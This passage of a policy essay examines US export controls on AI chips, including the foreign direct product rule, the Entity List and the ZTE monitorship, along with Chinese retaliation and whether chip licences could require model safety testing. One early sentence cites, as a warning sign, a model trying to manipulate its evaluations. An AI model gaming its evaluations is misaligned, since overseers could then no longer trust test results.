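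A similar list for AI would also be hard to use against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. The FATF has been much tougher on smaller countries. In 2016 its reviewers rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, a basic safeguard against money laundering, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. The FATF decides by consensus, so an AI body that worked the same way could hardly list either country.

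A grey list for AI might do better with the countries that host data centres for other people's models. The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia want foreign capital and American chips, and a bad report could endanger both. The UAE tightened its supervision of banks and prosecuted more money launderers to get off the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list, and it might inspect large training runs for similar reasons. Reviews would have to be far more frequent than the FATF's, which take years to cover all its members, because developers release new models every few months.

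In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or a model trying to manipulate its evaluations, and on which kinds of development would then slow or stop. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that both sides prefer to comply. Financial sanctions could help deter a Chinese developer with customers abroad, but they would do very little to deter one that works in yuan. China has no comparable leverage over American developers, because they do not need its currency.

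## The US foreign direct product rule and AI chips

A Chinese developer that pays its bills in yuan can mostly ignore the US Treasury, but it still needs chips. Taiwanese factories make most of the best ones, and American law would not normally apply there. But the US foreign direct product rule extends export controls to foreign-made goods made using American technology or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides who gets a licence.

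### One chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a company in London designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a data centre in Shanghai orders ten thousand. No American company is a party to the sale.

Whether US law applies to a chip depends partly on the equipment used to make it. The rule covers a plant's output if a major component of the plant is itself a product of certain US technology. In *Out of Control*, a 2026 critique of the rule, Teter notes that a major component can be any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One American testing machine may therefore be enough to bring every chip it handles under the rule. Tools account for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory, according to McGuire (2025), and American companies make several of the indispensable kinds.

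The chip also has to be powerful enough. BIS measures this by total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If the London design performs 500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is 8,000. BIS controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker ones. Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800.

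A chip that passes this product test needs a licence only for certain buyers and destinations, including China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan would also need one, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Japanese-owned data centre in Japan could normally buy the chips without a licence.

The exporter must therefore apply to BIS for a license, which BIS presumes it will refuse. If the factory ships the chips anyway, US officials cannot stop the cargo in Taiwan, but they can fine the factory and ban American companies from selling it tools, spare parts and software. Without those it would soon struggle to make chips for anyone, so the factory will almost certainly turn the order down.

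Chip manufacturers also have to check whether the chips they make are controlled. In 2024 a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC turned up in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that requires manufacturers to presume an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless BIS has approved its designer or the manufacturer can show otherwise.

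### Huawei from 2019 to 2024

The rule dates from 1959 and for sixty years applied mostly to military goods and satellites. BIS then extended it to commercial goods to cut off Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment.

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying controlled items to the listed foreign parties without a licence. American suppliers had to stop, but TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to those chips, and in August to almost any chip Huawei might buy that was made with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers took up the capacity and TSMC's sales kept growing.

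Huawei's revenue was 859 billion yuan in 2019 and 891 billion in 2020. In 2021 it fell by 29 per cent to 637 billion, a drop of nearly $40 billion, and revenue from phones and other consumer products halved. Part of the fall came from the sale of its Honor phone brand, but Huawei sold Honor because it could not get chips. Very few fines have hurt a company as much, although lost revenue is not the same as lost profit.

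The rule's effect on Huawei wore off. In August 2023 the company released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan. It also became China's leading designer of AI chips. BIS had set no standard of conduct that Huawei could meet to regain its supply, so Huawei's best option was to learn to do without American tools.

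### From chips to rented computing time

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the aim of the chip controls since 2018 as keeping the American lead in advanced chips and slowing China's progress. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the foreign direct product rule to AI chips bound for China, whoever the buyer was. BIS defined the controlled chips by how fast they computed and exchanged data, and Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions that exchanged data more slowly. A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test and began to require licences for Chinese companies' units in other countries. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment.

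In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a worldwide licence requirement. It favoured close allies and limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 leading chips each through 2027, unless their data centres qualified for special status. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it (Hogan Lovells, 2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

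The next change loosened the controls. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would deny licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), in force since 15 January, allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including the H200. For each chip model, an exporter may ship China at most half the total processing power it has shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China, which together could in theory perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under six hours.

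The relaxation covers only exports from the United States. To qualify, a chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the White House put a 25 per cent tariff on such chips the day before the rule took effect. President Trump linked the tariff to his earlier decision to allow H200 sales to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

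The abandoned framework had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' overseas units, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the framework, some exporters were unsure whether that requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Until further notice, however, data-centre operators acting in good faith could keep using the chips they already had.

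*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), published by FDD, a think tank that favours tighter controls, treats the guidance as an admission of failure. BIS made no such admission, and a spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said the requirements had been in place since 2023. But even on the spokesperson's account, exporters were unsure for a year whether a central rule applied to them, and the buyers kept their chips. The United States had ample reach to stop these sales but lacked a clear rule, or possibly the will to enforce one.

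These controls did not cover chips that Chinese companies used without owning. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that renting out computing power is not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but BIS issued its interim final rule on remote access first.

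The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It controls the chips rather than the rental of their computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. Operators must check who owns their customers, and those already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

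Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. That many chips, running continuously at 16-bit precision, would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule should cover almost any rented cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is American-owned. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

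### Leaks, fines and Chinese chips

Nobody knows how many controlled chips have reached China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 study for the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because smuggling is hidden. Tom's Hardware relays one unnamed source's guess that Chinese companies bought "hundreds of thousands" through their overseas units. That figure is rough at best, because the article's headline refers to chips but its text refers to servers, which commonly hold eight chips each.

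Very large buyers have also come under suspicion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and returned to the post within two weeks. According to PBS News, he told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

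The best-known penalty under the foreign direct product rule was for hard drives. Seagate, a company incorporated in Ireland, sold about $1.1 billion worth to Huawei after its competitors had stopped. Teter explains that the sales were illegal because Seagate used machines designed with controlled US technology to coat its disks in Singapore, which brought the drives under the rule when the customer was Huawei. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS put at more than twice its profit on the sales.

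A fine of twice the profit deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of being caught and punished is more than one in two. Such a fine may be enough to deter Seagate, because its competitors would notice if it kept a customer they had given up. A small reseller of servers is much harder to spot. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips. If Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate is about right, that case accounts for a small fraction of the smuggling.

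The controls still hurt Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. The sources have a reason to complain, but their estimate fits the rush of Chinese companies to rent servers in Southeast Asia.

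Chinese chips can partly replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest processors already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to the news site TechNode. This does not show that DeepSeek could train its best model without Nvidia, because training is more demanding than answering users' questions and requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

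ITIF (2025), a think tank critical of the controls, argues that they push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. It also reports that Beijing set up national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first fund came long before the ban on AI chips, so China would have built its chip industry anyway. But the controls left Chinese developers who might have preferred Nvidia with no alternative to Huawei. The threat to cut off chips will become less effective as Huawei's chips improve, so the United States cannot keep using it indefinitely.

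### Safety terms in the chip rules

None of these rules has made a developer test a model for dangerous abilities. The nearest attempts concern theft and military use.

The 2025 framework required a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models that anyone could download. A developer could still have released an untested closed model to the public through a website, as long as the weights stayed in a permitted place. BIS removed the control on weights as well when it formally repealed the framework in November 2026.

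Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a scheme under which, from October 2024, BIS could approve a foreign data centre in advance if it met high standards of physical and cyber security. American suppliers could then ship to it without a separate licence each time. The AI diffusion framework built on this scheme. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that the rules dictated where chips could go and how their owners had to secure them. Anthropic supported the framework in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), mainly as a way to compete with China and reduce smuggling. Good security matters for safety, since someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards, but it does not reveal what the model can do.

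The January 2026 rule requires an American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale to test a sample of the chips before any shipment to China. The laboratory must check that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed and certify the results. The rule does not require anyone to test the models that the buyer trains on the chips.

Exporters must also certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user not named in the application without BIS's approval. This provision comes closest to a safety term, because it restricts what a foreign company may do with a trained model after the chips have arrived.

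### Could a licence require evaluations?

Under existing law, BIS could probably make chip licences conditional on safety testing, for example by requiring developers to test any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP on licensed chips for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to send the results to the US government before release. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS require licences and take other action needed to carry out the act. BIS already justifies the November rule by citing the danger that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so these tests would fit the rule's stated purpose.

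In practice, BIS would add an item to the list of certifications in its regulations and change its policy for reviewing applications. The act exempts such rules from the usual public consultation, which allowed the January rule to take effect the day it was published. BIS has little experience testing models, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department, tests them.

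A general duty would need an act of Congress. A licence condition binds only companies that need a licence, so it would miss American developers using chips at home and Chinese developers using Huawei chips. A later administration could also drop the condition as easily as Trump's dropped the framework. Legislators could make it last by writing it into the 2018 act, as the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill in Congress, would do for chip licence requirements. Legislators would also have to explain why foreigners should face compulsory tests when the executive order of June 2026 ruled them out for Americans.

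Checking compliance would be difficult in China. Inspecting a chip doesn't reveal which models it has trained, and BIS would have to rely on the buyer's word unless the Chinese government let inspectors in. Enforcement looks more promising for chips rented in other countries. A data centre operator in Malaysia, for example, knows roughly how much computing power each customer uses and can cut a customer off within hours. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

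Under the November rule, BIS will review each data centre's application individually, so it could license an operator to serve Moonshot on condition that Moonshot submits its models to evaluators. If losing the chips would delay each release by six months and an evaluation would take one month, Moonshot would have a strong commercial reason to agree. Beijing might forbid this, and the evaluators would have to persuade Moonshot that they were not there to copy its work. But the penalty would be large and would depend on Moonshot's own conduct, and officials could lift it once Moonshot complied, an offer they never made to Huawei.

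Washington could extend this approach well beyond China's developers. Nenni's *US Considers Requiring Permits for Nvidia, AMD Global AI Chip Sales* reposts a Bloomberg report on draft regulations that would require American permission for AI chip shipments to anywhere in the world. Officials could then set conditions for every large foreign data centre that uses American chips. They might shelve the idea, according to the report. The November rule added only five countries.

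### Is the rule lawful?

Teter argues that part of the rule breaks both international and American law. She objects to the version that applies to certain companies on the Entity List. It bars anyone in the world from selling such a company nearly anything made with the relevant US technology, whether or not the product is dangerous, including a games console or an old laptop. She gives the example of a French robot vacuum cleaner that contains a basic chip from a factory the rule covers.

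Teter thinks the effects on America of a sale between two foreigners abroad are too remote to justify US regulation under international law, which leaves the protective principle as a possible basis. She accepts that this principle could cover the sale of any useful product to a missile manufacturer, but not the sale of a vacuum cleaner to an ordinary electronics company. States have wide freedom to judge their own security, but must do so in good faith. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel held that states may not relabel trade interests as security interests. Teter thinks the clearest sign of bad faith is that the Trump administration suspended a rule on the affiliates of listed companies in return for Chinese concessions on rare earth metals.

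Teter builds on this to argue that the 2018 act, read consistently with international law, gives BIS no power over harmless goods. The act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and says that controls the country imposes alone should be limited to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. Since 1804, American courts have preferred to read unclear statutes in ways that do not violate international law. Teter doubts that anyone could win on this point, though, because American judges defer to the government on security and no international court could make it obey.

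The government replies that these measures are vital to countering threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism. It has a reasonable case for controlling companies as well as products. A company that supplies an army can put ordinary components to military use, and Nvidia showed with its slowed-down chips how quickly a manufacturer can design around a list of specifications. The bargain over rare earths is also weaker evidence than Teter suggests, since American weapons makers need those metals. Her objection is much stronger for the junkyard computer, which she points out is also covered by the text of the rule.

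The AI chip controls mostly survive Teter's critique, because they name specific products that BIS considers dangerous, and she expects international law to defer to controls of that kind. The January 2026 policy is harder to defend, because if H200s in China threaten American security, a 25 per cent tariff does not reduce the threat. Defenders can answer that the chips are no longer the best and that the cap on sales preserves the American lead. By Teter's reasoning, BIS would have a stronger case if it released chips to developers whose models had been tested and found not to help with biological weapons, because that condition would at least address the danger BIS cites to justify the control.

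## The US Entity List and Chinese retaliation

The chip rules treat Chinese buyers much alike, so a careful developer in Beijing faces the same limits as a careless one. But the Entity List, which BIS used against Huawei in 2019, names individual companies. In principle, the United States could list a developer that released a dangerous model without testing it, and take the developer off the list once it let evaluators in.

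### How a listing works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which companies to list. The officials need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. They don't have to prove that it broke a law or hear its side first.

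In November 2026 the US Commerce Department listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of passing chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the notice cites a significant risk of diversion but does not assert that any diversion occurred. The listing was slow despite this low standard of proof. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the investigation began in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

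For most Chinese technology companies on the list, suppliers need a BIS licence for every item covered by US export controls, including ordinary laptops and software, and BIS refuses applications by default. A supplier that knowingly ships without a licence risks criminal prosecution.

A listed company can ask the committee to remove it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that such a request takes 15 hours to prepare. Winning the vote is harder. A majority of the committee can add a company, but removal has to be unanimous, so a single department can block it unless more senior officials overrule that department. Removal can still be quick if the company knows what to fix. Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of components, had Chinese units on the list in October 2025. The bureau let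 it resume normal business ten days after it took corrective action, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025).

BIS can also issue a denial order, which is harsher and usually punishes a proven breach of export law. Both measures differ from the Treasury's financial sanctions:

| | Entity List | Denial order | Blocking sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ground | A risk to US security or foreign policy | A breach of export law | Conduct named in a statute or executive order |
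| Main effect | Suppliers need a licence for controlled items | Nobody may supply controlled items, and the company may not trade in them | Americans must freeze its property and stop dealing with it |
| How it ends | A unanimous committee vote | A set date or a settlement | The Treasury removes the name |

An American company may still buy from a listed Chinese developer, pay it in dollars and build products on its models.

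### ZTE and its American monitors

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment with about 75,000 employees, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. It paid $892 million, and BIS suspended a seven-year denial order on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement. ZTE then falsely told BIS that it had disciplined 35 employees for their part in the case. BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018.

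ZTE relied on American companies for the processors in its phones, the optical parts in its network equipment and Google's software. On 9 May, twenty-four days after the order, it announced that its main operations had stopped. The order also hurt suppliers such as Acacia Communications, which had made about 30 per cent of its 2017 sales to ZTE and lost roughly a third of its market value in a day.

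President Trump soon announced that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business. He described the rescue as "reflective of the larger trade deal we are negotiating with China". In June BIS agreed to lift the order if ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow against future breaches, and replaced its board and senior management. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final defence bill. BIS lifted the order on 13 July.

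ZTE also had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators, chosen by BIS and answerable to it, who would work inside the company for ten years. BIS kept a new denial order in reserve for the same period. In August 2018 it appointed Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, to lead the team. ZTE already had an American monitor, appointed by the Texas judge who had accepted its guilty plea in 2017.

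The overseers' reports are confidential, so it is hard to establish how well this worked. The judge extended his monitor's term by two years, to 2022, after finding that ZTE's false statements about discipline had violated its probation. When the term ended, he found another violation, a former research director's part in a visa fraud scheme, but he let the probation expire. Federal prosecutors in Georgia had brought the visa fraud case, so it is little evidence that the monitor could detect misconduct. Still, the arrangement was at least workable, since ZTE stayed in business with American overseers on site and BIS did not activate the second order in those years.

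The ZTE case is a precedent for putting outside monitors inside a foreign technology company, but an AI developer would find monitors harder to accept. The coordinators at ZTE checked where American parts went, which they could largely do from sales and shipping records. An evaluator needs to use the developer's best model before release and may need to see how it was trained, and both are secrets a rival would pay for.

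The other condition was that ZTE could not operate without American suppliers, and no Chinese company could replace them at short notice. Beijing put up with the monitors for that reason. BIS could demand as much from an AI developer only if the developer were similarly dependent.

### Zhipu

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu and its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. BIS gave no details of the military work. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

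BIS listed Zhipu several weeks before the Seoul pledge's deadline for publishing a safety framework, so the listing cannot have been a punishment for breaking the pledge. Signing the pledge did not protect Zhipu from being listed, and BIS has never announced that publishing a framework or admitting outside testers would get the company off the list.

The listing restricted Zhipu less than it might appear. Since 2022, the chip rules had already barred all Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best processors. The listing also cut Zhipu off from the weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell to its Chinese competitors, and from ordinary American equipment and software. The loss is greater now that BIS is willing to consider exports of the H200 to China, because a listed buyer still faces a presumption of denial. But Zhipu could still rent computing power abroad and raise money. In January 2026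 it sold shares in Hong Kong for more than $500 million.

Zhipu's models improved quickly. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank among the world's top three on a major benchmark, according to *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). Anyone could download it, and *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) reported that it ran on Huawei chips. Zhipu added more than 50,000 Chinese chips that summer as its registered API users, who connect their own software to its models, approached seven million, according to *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (TechNode, 2026). In August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it said ran entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips. *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), the announcement as carried by a Chinese state site, put the model's price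 at about a fortieth of that of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model with the same score on a widely used index.

These claims come partly from the company itself and, like DeepSeek's, are about running models rather than training them. Zhipu might have done better without the listing, but it suffered nothing like ZTE's collapse.

By November 2026 Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The article attributed the delay to the new US rule on renting chips in overseas data centres and to steps by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both measures also affect Chinese developers that BIS has never listed. If the report is right, the rule on rented chips slowed Zhipu more visibly than 22 months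 on the Entity List had.

### Lessons for the other signatories

MiniMax and 01.AI, the other two Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, have not published frameworks either. All three companies had the same record on the pledge, but BIS listed only Zhipu, which it accused of helping the military.

A Chinese developer can learn from this to avoid military contracts, or at least hide them, and to buy Huawei chips before it needs them. It has no reason to think that testing its models would help, since skipping a test doesn't raise its expected penalty. Publishing a framework could even be risky. If the developer acknowledged in it that a model was good at finding software flaws, US officials might read that as evidence of military value.

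DeepSeek's case makes the signal more confusing. It never signed the safety pledge, yet it stayed off the list for reasons of trade while a less prominent company that had signed was on it. The interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Trump administration had still not carried out the listings by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid a clash with Beijing.

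None of this makes Zhipu's listing improper. If a laboratory helps a rival's army, its safety policy is irrelevant, and the Entity List exists for such cases. BIS could add a separate ground for listing, such as releasing a model above a set size without an evaluation, and state what the developer must do to be removed. Its legal standard is probably broad enough. The harder question is whether the US would go through with such a listing if China objected.

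### China's answer

On 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 Chinese companies connected with chipmaking to the Entity List. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, infrared lenses and ammunition. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals, including the dysprosium and terbium used in heat-resistant magnets. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Within weeks carmakers were short of magnets, and in May Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week.

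BIS published the affiliates rule that September. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company was usually free to buy American goods, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and order through that. The rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties had a combined stake of 50 per cent or more. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a data-centre operator and another owned 25 per cent, the operator fell under the rule. If the second stake were 15 per cent, it would not, although the supplier would have to look more closely. The rule probably extended the restrictions to thousands of companies that were not on the list.

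On 9 October 2025, China announced its widest export controls so far. They covered five more rare earths, some battery materials and industrial diamonds. They also applied to goods made outside China, much as the American foreign direct product rule does. For example, a Japanese company selling magnets to a Dutch maker of chip tools would need Beijing's permission if Chinese dysprosium made up at least 0.1 per cent of the magnets' value. The comparable American threshold for goods going to China is normally 25 per cent. The controls also covered magnets made with Chinese technology, even if the metal came from elsewhere.

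Other parts of the Chinese notice also resembled American practice. Officials would in principle refuse exports to parties on China's control lists and to subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by those parties. They would decide case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing cited the affiliates rule among its grievances. But it is very unlikely to have drafted such detailed controls in ten days, so the rule may have prompted Beijing to announce the controls more than to create them.

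The affiliates rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, citing bad management and the risk of losing its technology to China. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finish most of its chips. Honda cut production in North America, and people lost work.

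These events show that retaliation limited enforcement reach. American law still covered the Chinese companies, and American suppliers would have obeyed it. In the deterrence condition, *L*, the loss Washington could impose, was as large as ever. But *s*, the chance that Washington would impose it, fell because American and allied factories would suffer too.

### The truce after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. The provisions on magnets and other goods made abroad had been due to start in December, so they never came into force. The leaders later extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

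Both countries' measures were still suspended when the two men met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security had extended its suspension of the affiliates rule through 10 January. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same date for China's October controls. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony runs to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

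China's licensing of the first seven rare earths was never part of the pause and remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China can therefore slow the supply of the most important magnet metals at any time without ending the truce. In November, shipments were still far below their earlier level, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne.

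Reports differ on what the Shenzhen meeting settled. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two sides agreed to maintain the truce. Reuters noted that Beijing's official account did not mention it, and expected any extension to wait for the G20 summit in Miami in December. The truce probably survived the meeting without being renewed there. Unless the leaders extend it, the affiliates rule and the October controls will both return in January.

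Both governments kept penalizing companies during the truce. In June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build a supply of rare earths outside China. It said it was responding to an expanded American list of Chinese military companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the order also forbids people in other countries from passing Chinese-made dual-use goods to the ten companies. The US listed the Megaspeed companies five days after the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the meeting.

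China has held other penalties in reserve. In April 2025 it put 16 American entities on its export control list and barred 11 American firms from trading with or investing in China. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of both measures by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). During the suspension, Chinese companies must still apply for permission to deal with the listed entities, so officials decide whether to allow each sale.

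### Suppliers under two sets of orders

China can also pressure the suppliers that carry out American orders. Under rules from 2021, its commerce ministry can forbid Chinese companies to comply with a foreign law it considers unjustified, and those harmed by compliance can sue for compensation. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year allows similar lawsuits against anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures. The State Council's two regulations of April 2026 added to these powers.

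A Korean company might sell memory chips to a listed developer and also have a large factory in China. If it ships without a licence, it could lose the American tools it needs in every factory it owns. If it stops, the developer could sue it in a Chinese court, and officials could put it on China's blacklist. Losing the tools would normally be worse, so the company will probably stop shipping. But it may try to please both governments, for example by stopping only the sales that BIS would be likely to notice. That reduces *p*, the chance of detection, without anyone openly defying the listing.

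Outside monitors, such as an American compliance coordinator in a Chinese developer's office, would depend on Chinese staff to supply records, and Beijing could now forbid the staff to do so. Beijing accepted American monitoring in 2018 to save ZTE, but it might refuse if the developer already runs on Huawei chips.

### Penalties as bargaining chips

A developer considering a breach has to ask how long a penalty would last. In the earlier example with *s* at 0.6, the developer was deterred because the expected penalty was $12 billion and the gain from the breach was $10 billion. If there is a one-in-three chance that Washington would trade the penalty away before it did any harm, the expected penalty falls to $8 billion and the breach becomes profitable. The developer can benefit without conceding anything itself, because its government can secure the relief through trade concessions on goods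 such as soybeans or magnets.

Trading removals from the list for concessions also gives officials a reason to keep a reformed company on it. A developer that has let evaluators in and fixed its model ought to come off at once, but a negotiator will want to delay its removal if that might win a concession in the next round of talks. A developer that expects this has less reason to reform.

Negotiators would answer that a penalty gives the other side no reason to negotiate if it can't be traded away. Their best evidence is ZTE, where Xi asked for relief and the United States got a fine, new management and ten years of monitoring that it could never have imposed on a healthy company. Bargaining over export controls may also have made talks on AI safety possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders agreed to the channel in September 2026, while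 their trade talks continued and in the same month that they extended the truce.

That is a good argument for being willing to lift a penalty, but it depends on what the other side gives in return. ZTE's denial order punished breaches of export law, and most of what BIS obtained for lifting it was meant to prevent further breaches. The affiliates rule was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, but the United States suspended it in exchange for rare earths, and Chinese companies did nothing to make such purchases less likely. A safety penalty could still achieve its purpose through the first kind of deal, because relief would require admitting evaluators. The second kind would leave the model untested.

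The AI safety channel doesn't settle the matter, because neither side appears to have lifted a penalty in return for it, and talking does not oblige anyone to test a model. Beijing also has reasons to deliver slowly. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese have learned that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Holding something back protects them if Washington becomes tougher. If Beijing were as cautious about safety, it would deliver a few evaluations at a time and add more only if Washington didn't become tougher, which could be too late for a model that is ready for release.

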